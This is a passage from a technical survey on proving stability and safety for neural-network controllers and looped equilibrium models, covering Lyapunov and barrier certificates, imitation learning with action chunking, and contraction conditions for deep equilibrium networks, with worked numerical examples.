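| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the radii used in practice, between 0.141 and 0.3, the search found no false certificates for test images in the ordinarily trained 32-bit networks. Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers caused large rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had false certificates.

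Murray separately bounds how much the rounded output can differ from the exact one, and requires that much extra margin. The theory does not yet cover tanh or sigmoid, because computing them introduces further rounding.

For a controller, a bound of this kind can be converted into the d in the earlier inequality. If rounding adds at most 10⁻⁶ to V per step and κ is 0.1, V ends up at 10⁻⁵ or less. This is usually harmless because most proofs already exclude a larger neighbourhood of the target. Low-precision arithmetic or a network with very large internal values could make d much larger.

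Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid reasoning about rounding error by rounding the network's inputs to a grid and running the deployed program on every grid point. This is practical for networks with few inputs, such as those that replace lookup tables in an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

Rounding states to a grid affects stability because all states close to the target round to the same grid point and so receive the same input. With the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), that input is zero, so any small deviation from the target grows until the state reaches the next grid cell. The controller can keep the state near the target but cannot make it converge.

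### Guarantees from data

If engineers do not have the plant's equations, they can sometimes prove stability for every plant that fits their measurements. Hu and colleagues assume that the plant has the form

dx/dt = A·Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. The engineers record the state, the input and the rate of change of the state at a number of moments. If the samples are varied enough and free of noise, linear algebra recovers A exactly.

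When the data are noisy, many matrices fit them. The main theorem uses a known bound on the noise to give an inequality for V and the controller. If V is positive and the inequality holds at every state in the region other than the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable for every matrix that fits the data and the noise bound.

For example, suppose a plant follows dx/dt = ax + u, where a is unknown, and that dx/dt is measured as 1.2 at x = 1 and u = 0, with an error of at most 0.1. Then a lies between 1.1 and 1.3. With the controller u = −2x, dx/dt lies between −0.9x and −0.7x, so V = x² falls for every a in that range.

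In the general case, the noise enters the rate of change of V through a product of two quantities, p and q. The theorem separates them with the inequality 2pq ≤ αp² + q²/α, which holds for every positive α, and then replaces the part that contains the noise with its known upper bound. The training program adjusts α along with the networks.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate. The solver dReal verified the inequality throughout a box covering angles of up to 3.14 radians either way, except in a ball of radius 0.05 in rescaled units. Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues used a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearisation, which works if the ball's radius is below a threshold. The threshold was 0.21 in this case.

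This last step is not quite a proof, because the threshold depends on the largest second derivative of the closed loop inside the ball, and the method estimates it from sampled points, which may give too low a value. For the pendulum, the conclusion holds unless the estimate is too low by a factor of more than four. For the levitated ball, where the radius is 0.04 and the threshold 0.062, an underestimate by a factor of about 1.5 would be enough for the conclusion to fail.

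The theorem also assumes that the list of functions is complete. If the pendulum's air drag grows with the square of its velocity and the list contains no such term, the guarantee does not cover it. The theorem allows noise only in the recorded data, and assumes that the controller later runs on a plant without disturbances and reads its state exactly. The engineers must also know the equilibrium and the input that holds the plant there. For the levitated ball, that input is a voltage that depends on the ball's weight and the coil's resistance, both of which may be uncertain if the plant is unknown.

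More data do not necessarily help. The bound covers the total noise over all samples, so it grows as samples are added. Hu and colleagues report that this makes the inequality harder to satisfy, though they could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 samples.

### Guarantees under random disturbances

Some disturbances have no largest value, but engineers know their statistics. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study systems of the form

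dX = f(X)dt + σ(X)dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and σ sets how strongly it shakes the state. A lucky or unlucky push can always make V rise for a moment, so the theory uses the average rate at which V changes from each state. If this rate is negative at every state with V below some level c, except at the equilibrium, then a trajectory starting at x₀ stays in that set and converges with probability at least

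1 − V(x₀)/c.

The average of V over all possible trajectories never rises above its starting value V(x₀). A trajectory must reach V = c before it can leave the set. If this happens with probability p, those trajectories alone contribute pc to the average, so p is at most V(x₀)/c. The trajectories that never leave the set converge with probability one.

In their example, an oscillator with two variables, the verified function is approximately

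V(x) = 2.24x₁² − 1.56x₁x₂ + 1.46x₂², with c = 2.32.

At the starting state (0.5, 0), V is 0.56, so the probability of convergence is at least 76%. At (0.25, 0), the probability is at least 94%.

A second theorem uses a neural function W to extend the guarantee to a larger region. W need not satisfy the condition close to the equilibrium. If W decreases on average wherever the state is outside an inner set and W is below b, the state reaches the inner set without W crossing b with probability at least 1 − W(x₀)/b. If the quadratic V is at most c₁ on the inner set, the state then converges with probability at least 1 − c₁/c. The overall probability of convergence is at least the product of these two bounds.

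Noise can also help trajectories converge. Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories from a point outside the noise-free oscillator's region of attraction, and more than 10% converged because the noise carried them into that region.

Both theorems assume that f and σ are known exactly and that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The second condition excludes many practical cases, such as a drone that is still buffeted by wind after it reaches its target. If noise persists at the equilibrium, the state cannot converge to it. In discrete time, if V satisfies the earlier inequality on average at every state, the long-run average of V is still at most d/κ. But unbounded noise will normally push the state out of any bounded region eventually.

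### When a certificate exists and when one can find it

If all the assumptions hold and the closed loop is stable, converse theorems guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists. When trajectories converge fast enough, one such function is the sum of squared distances from the equilibrium along the whole future trajectory, as in the first section's matrix example. But for most nonlinear systems, evaluating this sum at even one state requires computing the system's entire infinite future trajectory, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. Wei and colleagues therefore describe converse theorems as typically non-constructive.

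The theorems don't help if no policy of the chosen kind can stabilise the plant. Weak motors are one cause, as the previous section showed. In 1983 Roger Brockett found another, which affects some vehicles however strong their motors are. He considered plants dx/dt = f(x, u) and continuous policies that depend only on the current state. If such a policy makes the target asymptotically stable, then f must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity vector from states and inputs near the target.

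To see why, add a small constant push p to the stable closed loop. The state stays trapped in a small region around the target, by the same reasoning as for the d/κ bound. By a topological theorem, a continuous flow trapped in such a region must have an equilibrium there. At that equilibrium the plant's velocity cancels the push, so f equals −p. Since p can be any small vector, f must take every small value.

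A simple wheeled vehicle fails this test. Let (x, y) be its position, θ its heading, v its speed and ω its turning rate:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

Suppose a vehicle that moves at speed v along its heading θ should park at the origin with heading 0. To move purely in the y direction, it needs v cos θ = 0 and v sin θ ≠ 0, which is impossible unless it has turned by 90 degrees. By Brockett's condition, no continuous policy that depends only on the current state can make this parking position asymptotically stable. This rules out every such neural network policy with the usual activation functions.

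Vehicles can still park, because a policy may also depend on time or switch abruptly between manoeuvres. The path-following vehicles in earlier sections avoid the problem because they only have to converge to a path while moving, not stop at a point on it.

In other cases the system is stable but its Lyapunov functions lie outside the family being searched. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo gave a simple example:

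dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, as the Lyapunov function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function on the whole plane. A trajectory that starts at (k, k), with k greater than 1, later passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) (from (10, 10), it passes through about (8103, 1)). A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the second point than at the first for every k. A polynomial that grows with x along the line y = 1 is exponentially large in k at the second point but only polynomially large at the first, so it violates this requirement when k is large enough. If the polynomial does not grow along that line, a similar argument works on another horizontal line.

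The difficulty arises far from the equilibrium at the origin. The polynomial x² + y² decreases along trajectories wherever y is below 1, except at the origin itself, so it proves stability near the origin. Failing to find a Lyapunov function among polynomials, or among neural networks of a fixed size, therefore does not show that a system is unstable.

No method can settle every case. In 2001 Vincent Blondel, Olivier Bournez, Pascal Koiran and John Tsitsiklis studied systems of the form

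x(t+1) = sat(Ax(t)),

where sat clips each entry to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. This is a neural network with a single layer, applied repeatedly to its own output. They proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for these systems: no program can take an arbitrary matrix A and always report correctly whether every trajectory converges stably to 0.

A proof is still possible for a particular matrix. For example, the system is unstable if the spectral radius of A is above 1. If the operator norm of A is below 1, the system is stable because clipping never increases the length of a vector. A verifier also has an easier task because it only has to check one given V on a bounded region. But when the search for V fails, an engineer often cannot tell whether the loop is unstable, V needs a different form, or the search needs more time.

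## Does a stable controller do the task it was built for?

The designer of a controller specifies the target state in advance. If the Lyapunov function is zero at that state and the model matches the plant, a stability proof shows that the plant ends up there. Reaching the target state is most of the task for a drone that has to hover in place. But a faulty sensor can shift the target, and the proof guarantees little about the route or the time taken. For many robot tasks, engineers don't specify a target and instead train a policy to copy an expert.

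### A biased sensor

Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with target 0, and a controller that multiplies its sensor reading by −0.7. If the sensor has a constant bias b, it reads x + b, and the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.7b.

With a sensor bias of b, the state settles at −1.4b instead of the target, 0. Its distance from −1.4b halves at every step whatever b is, and |x + 1.4b| is a valid Lyapunov function. The loop is therefore as stable with a bias of 10, when the state settles at −14, as it is with no bias. Engineers often make a controller add up past readings so that the reading goes to zero. The state then settles at −b, which is closer to 0 but still wrong. They need a second measurement to find the bias.

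### A wall in the way

The first section's matrix A takes the state (0, 1) through (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.125). If there is a wall where the first coordinate equals 0.8, the state crosses it in the first step and crosses back in the third. The Lyapunov function V from the same section still decreases at every step.

Proving that the state never crosses the wall requires a set that contains the starting state, lies clear of the wall and that the state cannot leave. Sublevel sets of V can serve this purpose, and the largest one clear of the wall is V < 0.736. For positive s, it contains the starting state (0, s) only up to s = 0.41. But the first coordinate never exceeds s on the trajectory from (0, s), so every s below 0.8 is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains that this method rejects so many safe states because it also keeps the state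 inside every smaller sublevel set, which safety doesn't require.

A barrier function h drops that requirement. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, in continuous time, the state cannot leave the set if h is not falling at any point of the boundary (provided that the gradient of h is nonzero there). The modern version applies throughout the set:

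dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero.

Suppose a cart's velocity is the control input, dx/dt = u, and there is a wall at x = 0.8. With h = 0.8 − x and α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.8 − x. The cart may approach the wall at a speed of up to 0.5 when x = 0.3, but only up to 0.1 when x = 0.7, so it never reaches the wall. If a gust pushes it past 0.8, the condition requires a negative velocity, which moves it back. A safety filter enforces this condition on any controller, including a neural network, by changing the proposed input as little as possible, as the earlier projection does for Lyapunov functions.

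### Safe and stuck

The barrier condition and the Lyapunov condition can require different inputs. Ames and colleagues describe a controller that prioritises safety by always meeting the barrier condition, though it may violate the Lyapunov condition at a penalty.

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives an example in which a controller stabilises a robot away from its target. The robot can move in any direction in the plane, its target is the origin, and its controller is designed to reduce V = 3x₁² + ½x₂² while avoiding a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). Starting from (4, 4), the robot stops at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), where V is 10.1. The obstacle blocks the direct path to the target, and sliding along its edge would at first increase V, to 10.9 after 30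 degrees. The robot therefore stays at this unwanted equilibrium, which is asymptotically stable.

The shape of V affects whether the robot gets stuck. With V = ½x₁² + ½x₂², sliding sideways lowers V, so only a robot that starts exactly above the obstacle gets stuck. Reis and colleagues add a condition that rotates V as the robot nears the edge, and they prove that no equilibria remain there. But *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that adding a filter to a stabilising controller can also produce endless cycles, or trajectories that run off to infinity.

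*Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) notes that, with a bounded obstacle, there may be no continuous policy that is both safe and stabilising. Roughly, robots behind the obstacle must pass it on one side or the other, and a continuous policy leaves some starting point in between from which the robot does neither. A smooth controller that is safe and stabilising does exist when the two conditions are strictly compatible, meaning that at every safe state some input meets both with room to spare, according to *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024). *Construction of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions from CLF-CBF Pairs* (2026) merges the Lyapunov function V and the barrier function into one certificate for cases in which a controller based on V alone would break the safety constraint.

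### Too slow to be useful

The loop x(t+1) = 0.999x(t) is stable from every starting state, but it removes only 0.1% of the error per step. At 20 steps per second, halving the error takes 35 seconds (693 steps), and removing 99% of it takes almost four minutes. This is why Yang and colleagues require V to fall by at least a fraction κ at each step.

### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert performing a task, often a person steering the robot by hand, and train a policy to output the expert's action at each recorded state. The policy's small errors take the robot to states the expert never visited. The policy was not trained on those states, so it may make larger errors there, a problem called compounding error.

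Stability helps if it holds for the learned policy's closed loop. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a strong form of stability in which the effect of any change to the state or inputs must shrink by a factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a constant C. If the learned loop has this property and the policy's slope is at most L, the extra cost of using the policy is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total error on the expert's trajectories. This factor does not grow with the number of steps H.

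The learner usually can't check that property because it doesn't know the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that stability everywhere else is not enough. They assume that

- the plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations are free of noise,
- the plant is stable in this strong sense both on its own and with the expert in control,
- the learner does not know the plant and cannot experiment with it or question the expert,
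- the learned policy depends only on the current state, its average action is a smooth function of that state, and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere.

They construct a family of such problems in which it is possible to learn the expert's actions, on the expert's own states, to within an error of order ε that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Yet for any learning method that returns a policy of this kind, some problem in the family makes the extra cost at least a constant times

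min(1.05ᴴε, 1/(ML²)),

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the average action. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The core of the proof is a pair of plants x(t+1) = Aᵢx(t) + u(t) with experts u = Kᵢx. For one choice of their parameter, the matrices are

- A₁ = [[1.4, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.2]] and K₁ = [[−1.4, −0.6], [0.6, 0]],
- A₂ = [[−0.9, 0.6], [0, 0.2]] and K₂ = [[0.9, −0.6], [0, 0]].

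Both plants are stable on their own, with spectral radii of 0.8 and 0.9, and both are stable with their experts. All the demonstrated states in this part of the state space have a first coordinate of 0. At these states, both experts output (−0.6x₂, 0) and both plants respond identically, so the learner cannot identify its plant.

Suppose a small error makes the first coordinate nonzero, and the learned policy outputs *a* times that coordinate. Each step then multiplies the coordinate by 1.4 + *a* in the first plant and by *a* − 0.9 in the second. The error shrinks in the first plant only if *a* is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if *a* is between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, *a* = −0.25, lets the error grow by 15% per step. Applying no control at all would be stable in both plants, but it would not copy the expert. In the full proof,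 the initial error comes from an added region where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction. During training, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error when controlling the plant rose. Random inputs did better over time than every learned policy, because the plant was stable enough for their effects to die out.

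The result is worse if the plant is unstable on its own, because no learning method then avoids exponential growth, even if the policy is random or remembers the past. The growth rate is 2ᴴ, up to a fixed ceiling. The construction behind this result needs more state variables for longer tasks, about 43 for 100 steps.

### Executing actions in chunks

Many robot policies now output a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before measuring the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent compounding error if the plant is stable on its own, the chunks are long enough, and they come from a policy that stabilises the learner's model of the plant, even if that model is wrong. The error in use is then at most a constant times the error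 on expert data, however long the task.

The pair of plants shows why. Suppose the learner controls the first plant with a model of the second, so it uses a = 0.9. If it measures the state at every step, an error in the first coordinate grows by a factor of 2.3 per step. If it plans a chunk of actions, the model predicts that the first action will remove the error, so the later actions are zero and the plant recovers by itself. The first coordinate is still 1.85 times its starting value after a chunk of 10 steps, but only 0.38 times after 20. In this example, the loop is stable with chunks of 15 steps or more.

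Chunking does raise success rates considerably. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. Their results on simulated manipulation tasks include these success rates, in per cent:

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
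|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay was enough to come close to chunking on the Libero tasks, but the other tasks needed a delay chosen at random at each step. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from using older observations, which contain less accumulated error, and from combining predictions made at different delays. For smooth deterministic systems, they prove the same worst-case bound for chunks of k actions and delays of k steps, proportional to (k+1)^(H/k) instead of 2ᴴ. For H = 100 and k = 10, this is about 3 × 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰, which is much smaller but still too large to be a useful guarantee.

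Chunking may also help for reasons unrelated to stability. Human experts pause, for example to check a grip, and a policy that sees only one or two frames cannot tell how long it has been waiting. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026) replaced the human demonstrations with ones from experts that need no memory. Policies trained on these did best with chunks of one action, or close to it, in all four simulated tasks. Compounding error seemed to dominate only when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations of a furniture-assembly task, chunks of four actions were best even with the memoryless expert. With 1,000 demonstrations from an expert that did use memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and replanned after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which used chunks of six actions.

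Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a deterministic expert that saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest the cause was the small amount of data or the expert's success rate of about 70%. Keeping only the successful runs can make an expert look as if it used memory.

The theorem's assumption about the plant may rarely hold in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested it in twelve simulated tasks by changing one action at many states, by about a trained policy's typical error, and replaying the remaining actions unchanged. Over 24 steps, the resulting deviation clearly shrank, at a rate that would at least halve it in that time, at no more than 5.5% of states in any data set. It clearly grew at 3% to 31% of states. At the others, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify, but the median deviation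 grew slightly in every data set. Letting the policy replan at every step rarely made a growing deviation shrink. These measurements don't show which chunk length succeeds most often, but they make it doubtful that the plant's stability explains the gains from chunking.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Chunking can do harm on plants that are unstable by themselves. Zhang and colleagues found it disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For such plants, they instead add random noise to the actions the plant receives while the expert performs the task, but record the actions the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small errors. In the pair of plants, when noise moves the first coordinate to 0.1, the first expert responds with −0.14 and the second with +0.09, so the learner can tell the two experts apart.

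Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the learned policy's error in use grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. The plant must be stable with the expert in control, though not necessarily on its own. The plant, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, and the noise must stay below a limit set by that smoothness.

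On HalfCheetah, noise of about 0.4 per motor, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved the learned policy. Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined it. Noise added in a single round of data collection worked about as well as DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly corrects the learner's mistakes. The smoothness assumption is a limitation for manipulation, because forces change abruptly when a gripper touches an object. Zhang and colleagues also caution that uniform random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks.

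## When does a network applied repeatedly to its own state settle?

In a model that applies a network repeatedly to its own hidden state, the network is the whole system, so the designer can choose the entire map, whereas a robot's designer can choose only the controller and not the plant. But nobody can specify the target state in advance, because it is the answer the model has yet to work out. The state therefore has to settle at a point that depends on the question.

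For example, suppose the hidden state is one number z, the input is one number x, and each step replaces z with 0.5z + x. If x = 3 and z starts at 0, the state goes through 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63 and approaches 6. For any x, the state settles at 2x from every starting point.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

An ordinary deep network has a fixed number of layers, but a looped model can run for any number of steps. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that the hidden states of such models tended towards a fixed point as the number of steps grew. They proposed to skip the steps and solve the equation

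z = f(z, x)

for z. They called a model that does this a deep equilibrium model. In the example, z = 0.5z + x gives z = 2x at once. For a large network, a root-finding program searches for a state at which f(z, x) − z is zero.

A deep equilibrium model that uses a root finder can also return a fixed point that is unstable under repetition. For example, the map −2z + 3x has the fixed point x, but each application doubles the distance between z and x. Newton's method still finds x in one step.

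Training an ordinary network requires storing the intermediate states of every layer in order to compute the gradient. At a fixed point z*, one can instead differentiate the equation itself. For a weight θ,

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the state at z*. If the map is wz + x with w = 0.5, then J is 0.5 and ∂f/∂w is z* = 2x, so the formula gives 4x. Differentiating the solution x/(1 − w) directly gives the same result. The memory needed does not depend on the number of solver steps, and Bai and colleagues' language models used up to 88% less of it in training.

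This method does not guarantee that a fixed point exists or that the solver will find it. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, report that solvers needed more steps as training progressed, in some cases over three times as many by the end. Small design changes could also make the models fail. One transformer version diverged after about 25,000 training steps when they moved its normalisation layers, and another failed after about 18,000 when they removed a constraint on its weights.

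### Banach's theorem

The Lipschitz constant L of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a contraction is a map with L below 1. The first section applied Banach's theorem to the whole space, but the theorem also holds on a closed region that the map sends into itself. If the map is a contraction on that region, the region contains exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory that starts in the region converges to it.

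The proof uses the fact that each step is at most L times as long as the one before. The total length of the steps is therefore at most s/(1 − L), where s is the length of the first, so the sequence converges. Its limit is a fixed point because f is continuous. There can't be a second fixed point, because the map would leave the distance between the two unchanged, and a contraction shrinks every positive distance.

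The same sum gives a rule for when to stop iterating. If applying the map moves the state by r, the state was at most r/(1 − L) from the fixed point before that step. This bound is 2r for L = 0.5 but 100r for L = 0.99, so a small step alone does not show that the state is close to a fixed point.

In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) apply the theorem on a ball to their attractor models, a recent descendant of deep equilibrium models. An ordinary transformer produces an initial output, and a second, usually smaller transformer refines that output until it stops changing. They point out that a trained transformer block need not be a contraction on any such ball. In their experiments, the Jacobian's norm at the fixed point was generally below 1, which gives a contraction in some neighbourhood of that point, of unknown size.

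### Forcing a contraction

A designer can make a map a contraction by limiting the Lipschitz constants of its layers so that their product is below 1, since the constant of the whole map is at most that product. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1, and the constant of a weight matrix W is its operator norm. If that norm exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplying W by c/‖W‖ reduces the norm to c.

*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) describes an architecture with a Lipschitz constant below 1, which makes both the repeated application and the gradient computation converge. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a looped transformer multiplies the state by a factor α before each pass through the block. If the block's Lipschitz constant is λ, the loop is a contraction whenever αλ is below 1.

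Limits that guarantee convergence can exclude many maps that would settle anyway. Buehlmaier tested a toy loop with eight state variables and a gain that controls the strength of a tanh layer. Banach's theorem guarantees convergence for gains below 0.117, but the loop still settled at 0.25 and began to wander only at 0.30. The bound assumes that tanh has its maximum slope of 1 everywhere, but its slope at the fixed point was lower.

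Another method pulls the state towards a fixed anchor u at every step, replacing T(z) with βu + (1 − β)T(z). This multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1 − β, but *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves that it also moves the fixed point unless u was already a fixed point. For example, the map −z + 2x has the fixed point x, but applying it repeatedly makes the state jump back and forth around x forever. With u = 0 and β = 0.5, the map becomes −0.5z + x, which converges, but to 2x/3 instead of x.

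### Monotone operator networks

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, found a weaker condition that still guarantees a unique fixed point. Their network solves

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where σ is an activation function such as ReLU. They require that

vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖²

for every vector v and some m > 0. This limits how strongly W can push a state further in its own direction, but not how strongly it can push back or rotate it. With one neuron, W can be any number up to 1 − m, including −3 or −100, whereas the operator-norm test allows only numbers between −1 and 1.

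There cannot be two different fixed points. Let v be the difference between any two fixed points, so that the inputs to σ differ by Wv and the outputs by v. Because σ has a slope between 0 and 1, each output entry changes by no more than its input entry does, and never in the opposite direction, so ‖v‖² is at most vᵀWv. By the condition, vᵀWv is at most (1 − m)‖v‖². Both bounds can hold only if v is zero, which means the two fixed points are the same.

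The condition holds exactly when W has the form

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

for some matrices A and B. The term B − Bᵀ contributes nothing to vᵀWv, and −AᵀA can only lower it. Training can therefore change A and B freely, much as it changes X in the recurrent equilibrium networks described earlier.

Plain repetition may still fail to find the fixed point. For z = ReLU(−3z + x) with x = 4, the fixed point is 1, but repetition from 0 gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Winston and Kolter take only a fraction α of each step, which for ReLU means

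z(k+1) = ReLU((1 − α)z(k) + α(Wz(k) + Ux + b)).

With α = 0.2, the first three iterates in the example are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. This damped iteration converges for every positive α below 2m/L², where L is the operator norm of I − W. In the example, m and L are both 4, so the bound is 0.5. The paper's condition also includes α equal to the bound, but at 0.5 the example alternates between 0 and 2. A second method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for every positive α and usually in fewer steps, but it requires inverting a matrix that contains W.

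In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network of this kind with 172,000 parameters classified 74.0% of test images correctly, while the best comparable model with a guaranteed unique solution reached 58.9%. A version with a million parameters reached 89.0%. Ordinary deep equilibrium models with the same structure as another of the small networks diverged within a few passes through the data. The guarantee does not make the solver fast, however, since L grew during training and the number of steps grew with it.

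*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies rounding the weights, which can reduce the margin m. If rounding changes W by a matrix with operator norm e, the margin is still at least m − e, so the fixed point remains unique as long as e is below m.

### Penalising the Jacobian

Bai and colleagues' 2021 method adds a penalty to the training loss without changing the architecture. The penalty is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of J at the fixed point, which is the sum of the squares of J's entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, which is never smaller than the spectral radius, so reducing the first tends to reduce the other two. A program can estimate the Frobenius norm without writing out J by multiplying J by a random vector and measuring the length of the result.

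On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the unpenalised transformer needed 30 solver steps to reach a perplexity of 24.0 (lower perplexity means better next-word prediction). Stopping it after 12 steps raised the perplexity to 29.2, but a model trained with the penalty reached 24.9 in 12 steps. The version with moved normalisation layers, which had diverged without the penalty, trained successfully with it and reached 24.5.

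The penalty doesn't guarantee that a model converges. It applies only at the states that the solver reaches on training data, and it competes with the main training objective. The Frobenius norm is also a loose bound. For 0.9 times the identity matrix in 100 dimensions, the norm is 9, even though the map shrinks distances by a tenth at every step. Bai and colleagues write that their method "only empirically alleviates" the growing instability.

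Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training through a fixed point favours stable maps even without a penalty. The gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, so training should be unable to push an eigenvalue past 1. But an eigenvalue can also leave the stable range through −1, where the factor is only ½. Their language models also use an approximate gradient that replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I, so the argument does not apply to them. The growing solver counts in the 2021 experiments are further evidence against relying on this effect.

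### Why transformers resist

Transformers rely on self-attention, which replaces the vector at each position in a text with a weighted average over all positions. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

The problem appears in a text with three positions that hold the numbers 0, s and −s, when the trained weights are all 1. The first position gives equal weight to all three numbers, so its output is 0. If its number rises slightly, it gives more weight to s and less to −s, and its output changes (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as the number. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

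If the inputs are bounded, a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but it depends on their range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bound on this constant grows with the length of the text as well as with the size of the inputs. Normalisation layers keep the inputs bounded, but they do not bring the constant below 1.

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot products with squared distances, which gives a finite constant if each attention head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, which normally have separate ones. According to *LipsFormer* (2023), this sharing lowers performance. Its own version of attention compares the directions of the vectors and does not need shared matrices. Neither version is a contraction until a designer scales it down. Designers of looped transformers therefore usually have to settle for local stability, which they can check only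 at the fixed points a trained model reaches.

### Why the input has to come back at every step

Labovich sets out three requirements for a looped model that can run for any number of steps:

- Its fixed points attract nearby states.
- Its fixed points depend on the input.
- Both properties hold over a broad range of weights, so that training can find them.

The second requirement is hard to meet if the input serves only as the starting state. Suppose each step replaces z with 0.5z + c, where c is a fixed weight, and the model starts at z = x. After t steps, the state is 2c + (x − 2c)/2ᵗ, which converges to 2c whatever the input is. For inputs 3 and 7, the states are only about 0.004 apart after ten steps. If each step adds x instead of c, the states for these inputs converge to 6 and 14.

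A nonlinear map can have several fixed points, so the state it settles to can carry information about the input. For example, applying tanh(2z) repeatedly takes every positive starting point to about 0.96 and every negative one to about −0.96, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Labovich proves that for almost all weights, a looped model that does not receive its input again has at most countably many fixed points. For these weights, J has no eigenvalue equal to 1 at any solution of f(z) − z = 0, so each fixed point is isolated. If normalisation keeps the state in a bounded set, there are only finitely many. The proof assumes that small changes to the state and the weights together can move f(z) − z in every direction, which is true, for example, if the model adds a trainable number to each output.

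This proof does not rule out a model with one fixed point for each of the about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed sudoku grids, since a countable set can be that large. Labovich's second argument explains why such a model would be hard to train. The sensitivity of the final state to the input is a product of Jacobians, one for each step. Near an attracting fixed point, the Jacobians all have size below some constant less than 1 in a suitable norm, so the product shrinks exponentially. The training signal then contains almost no information about how the input should affect the result. If the Jacobian at the fixed point has a spectral radius above 1, the sensitivity need not vanish, but the state almost never reaches the fixed point.

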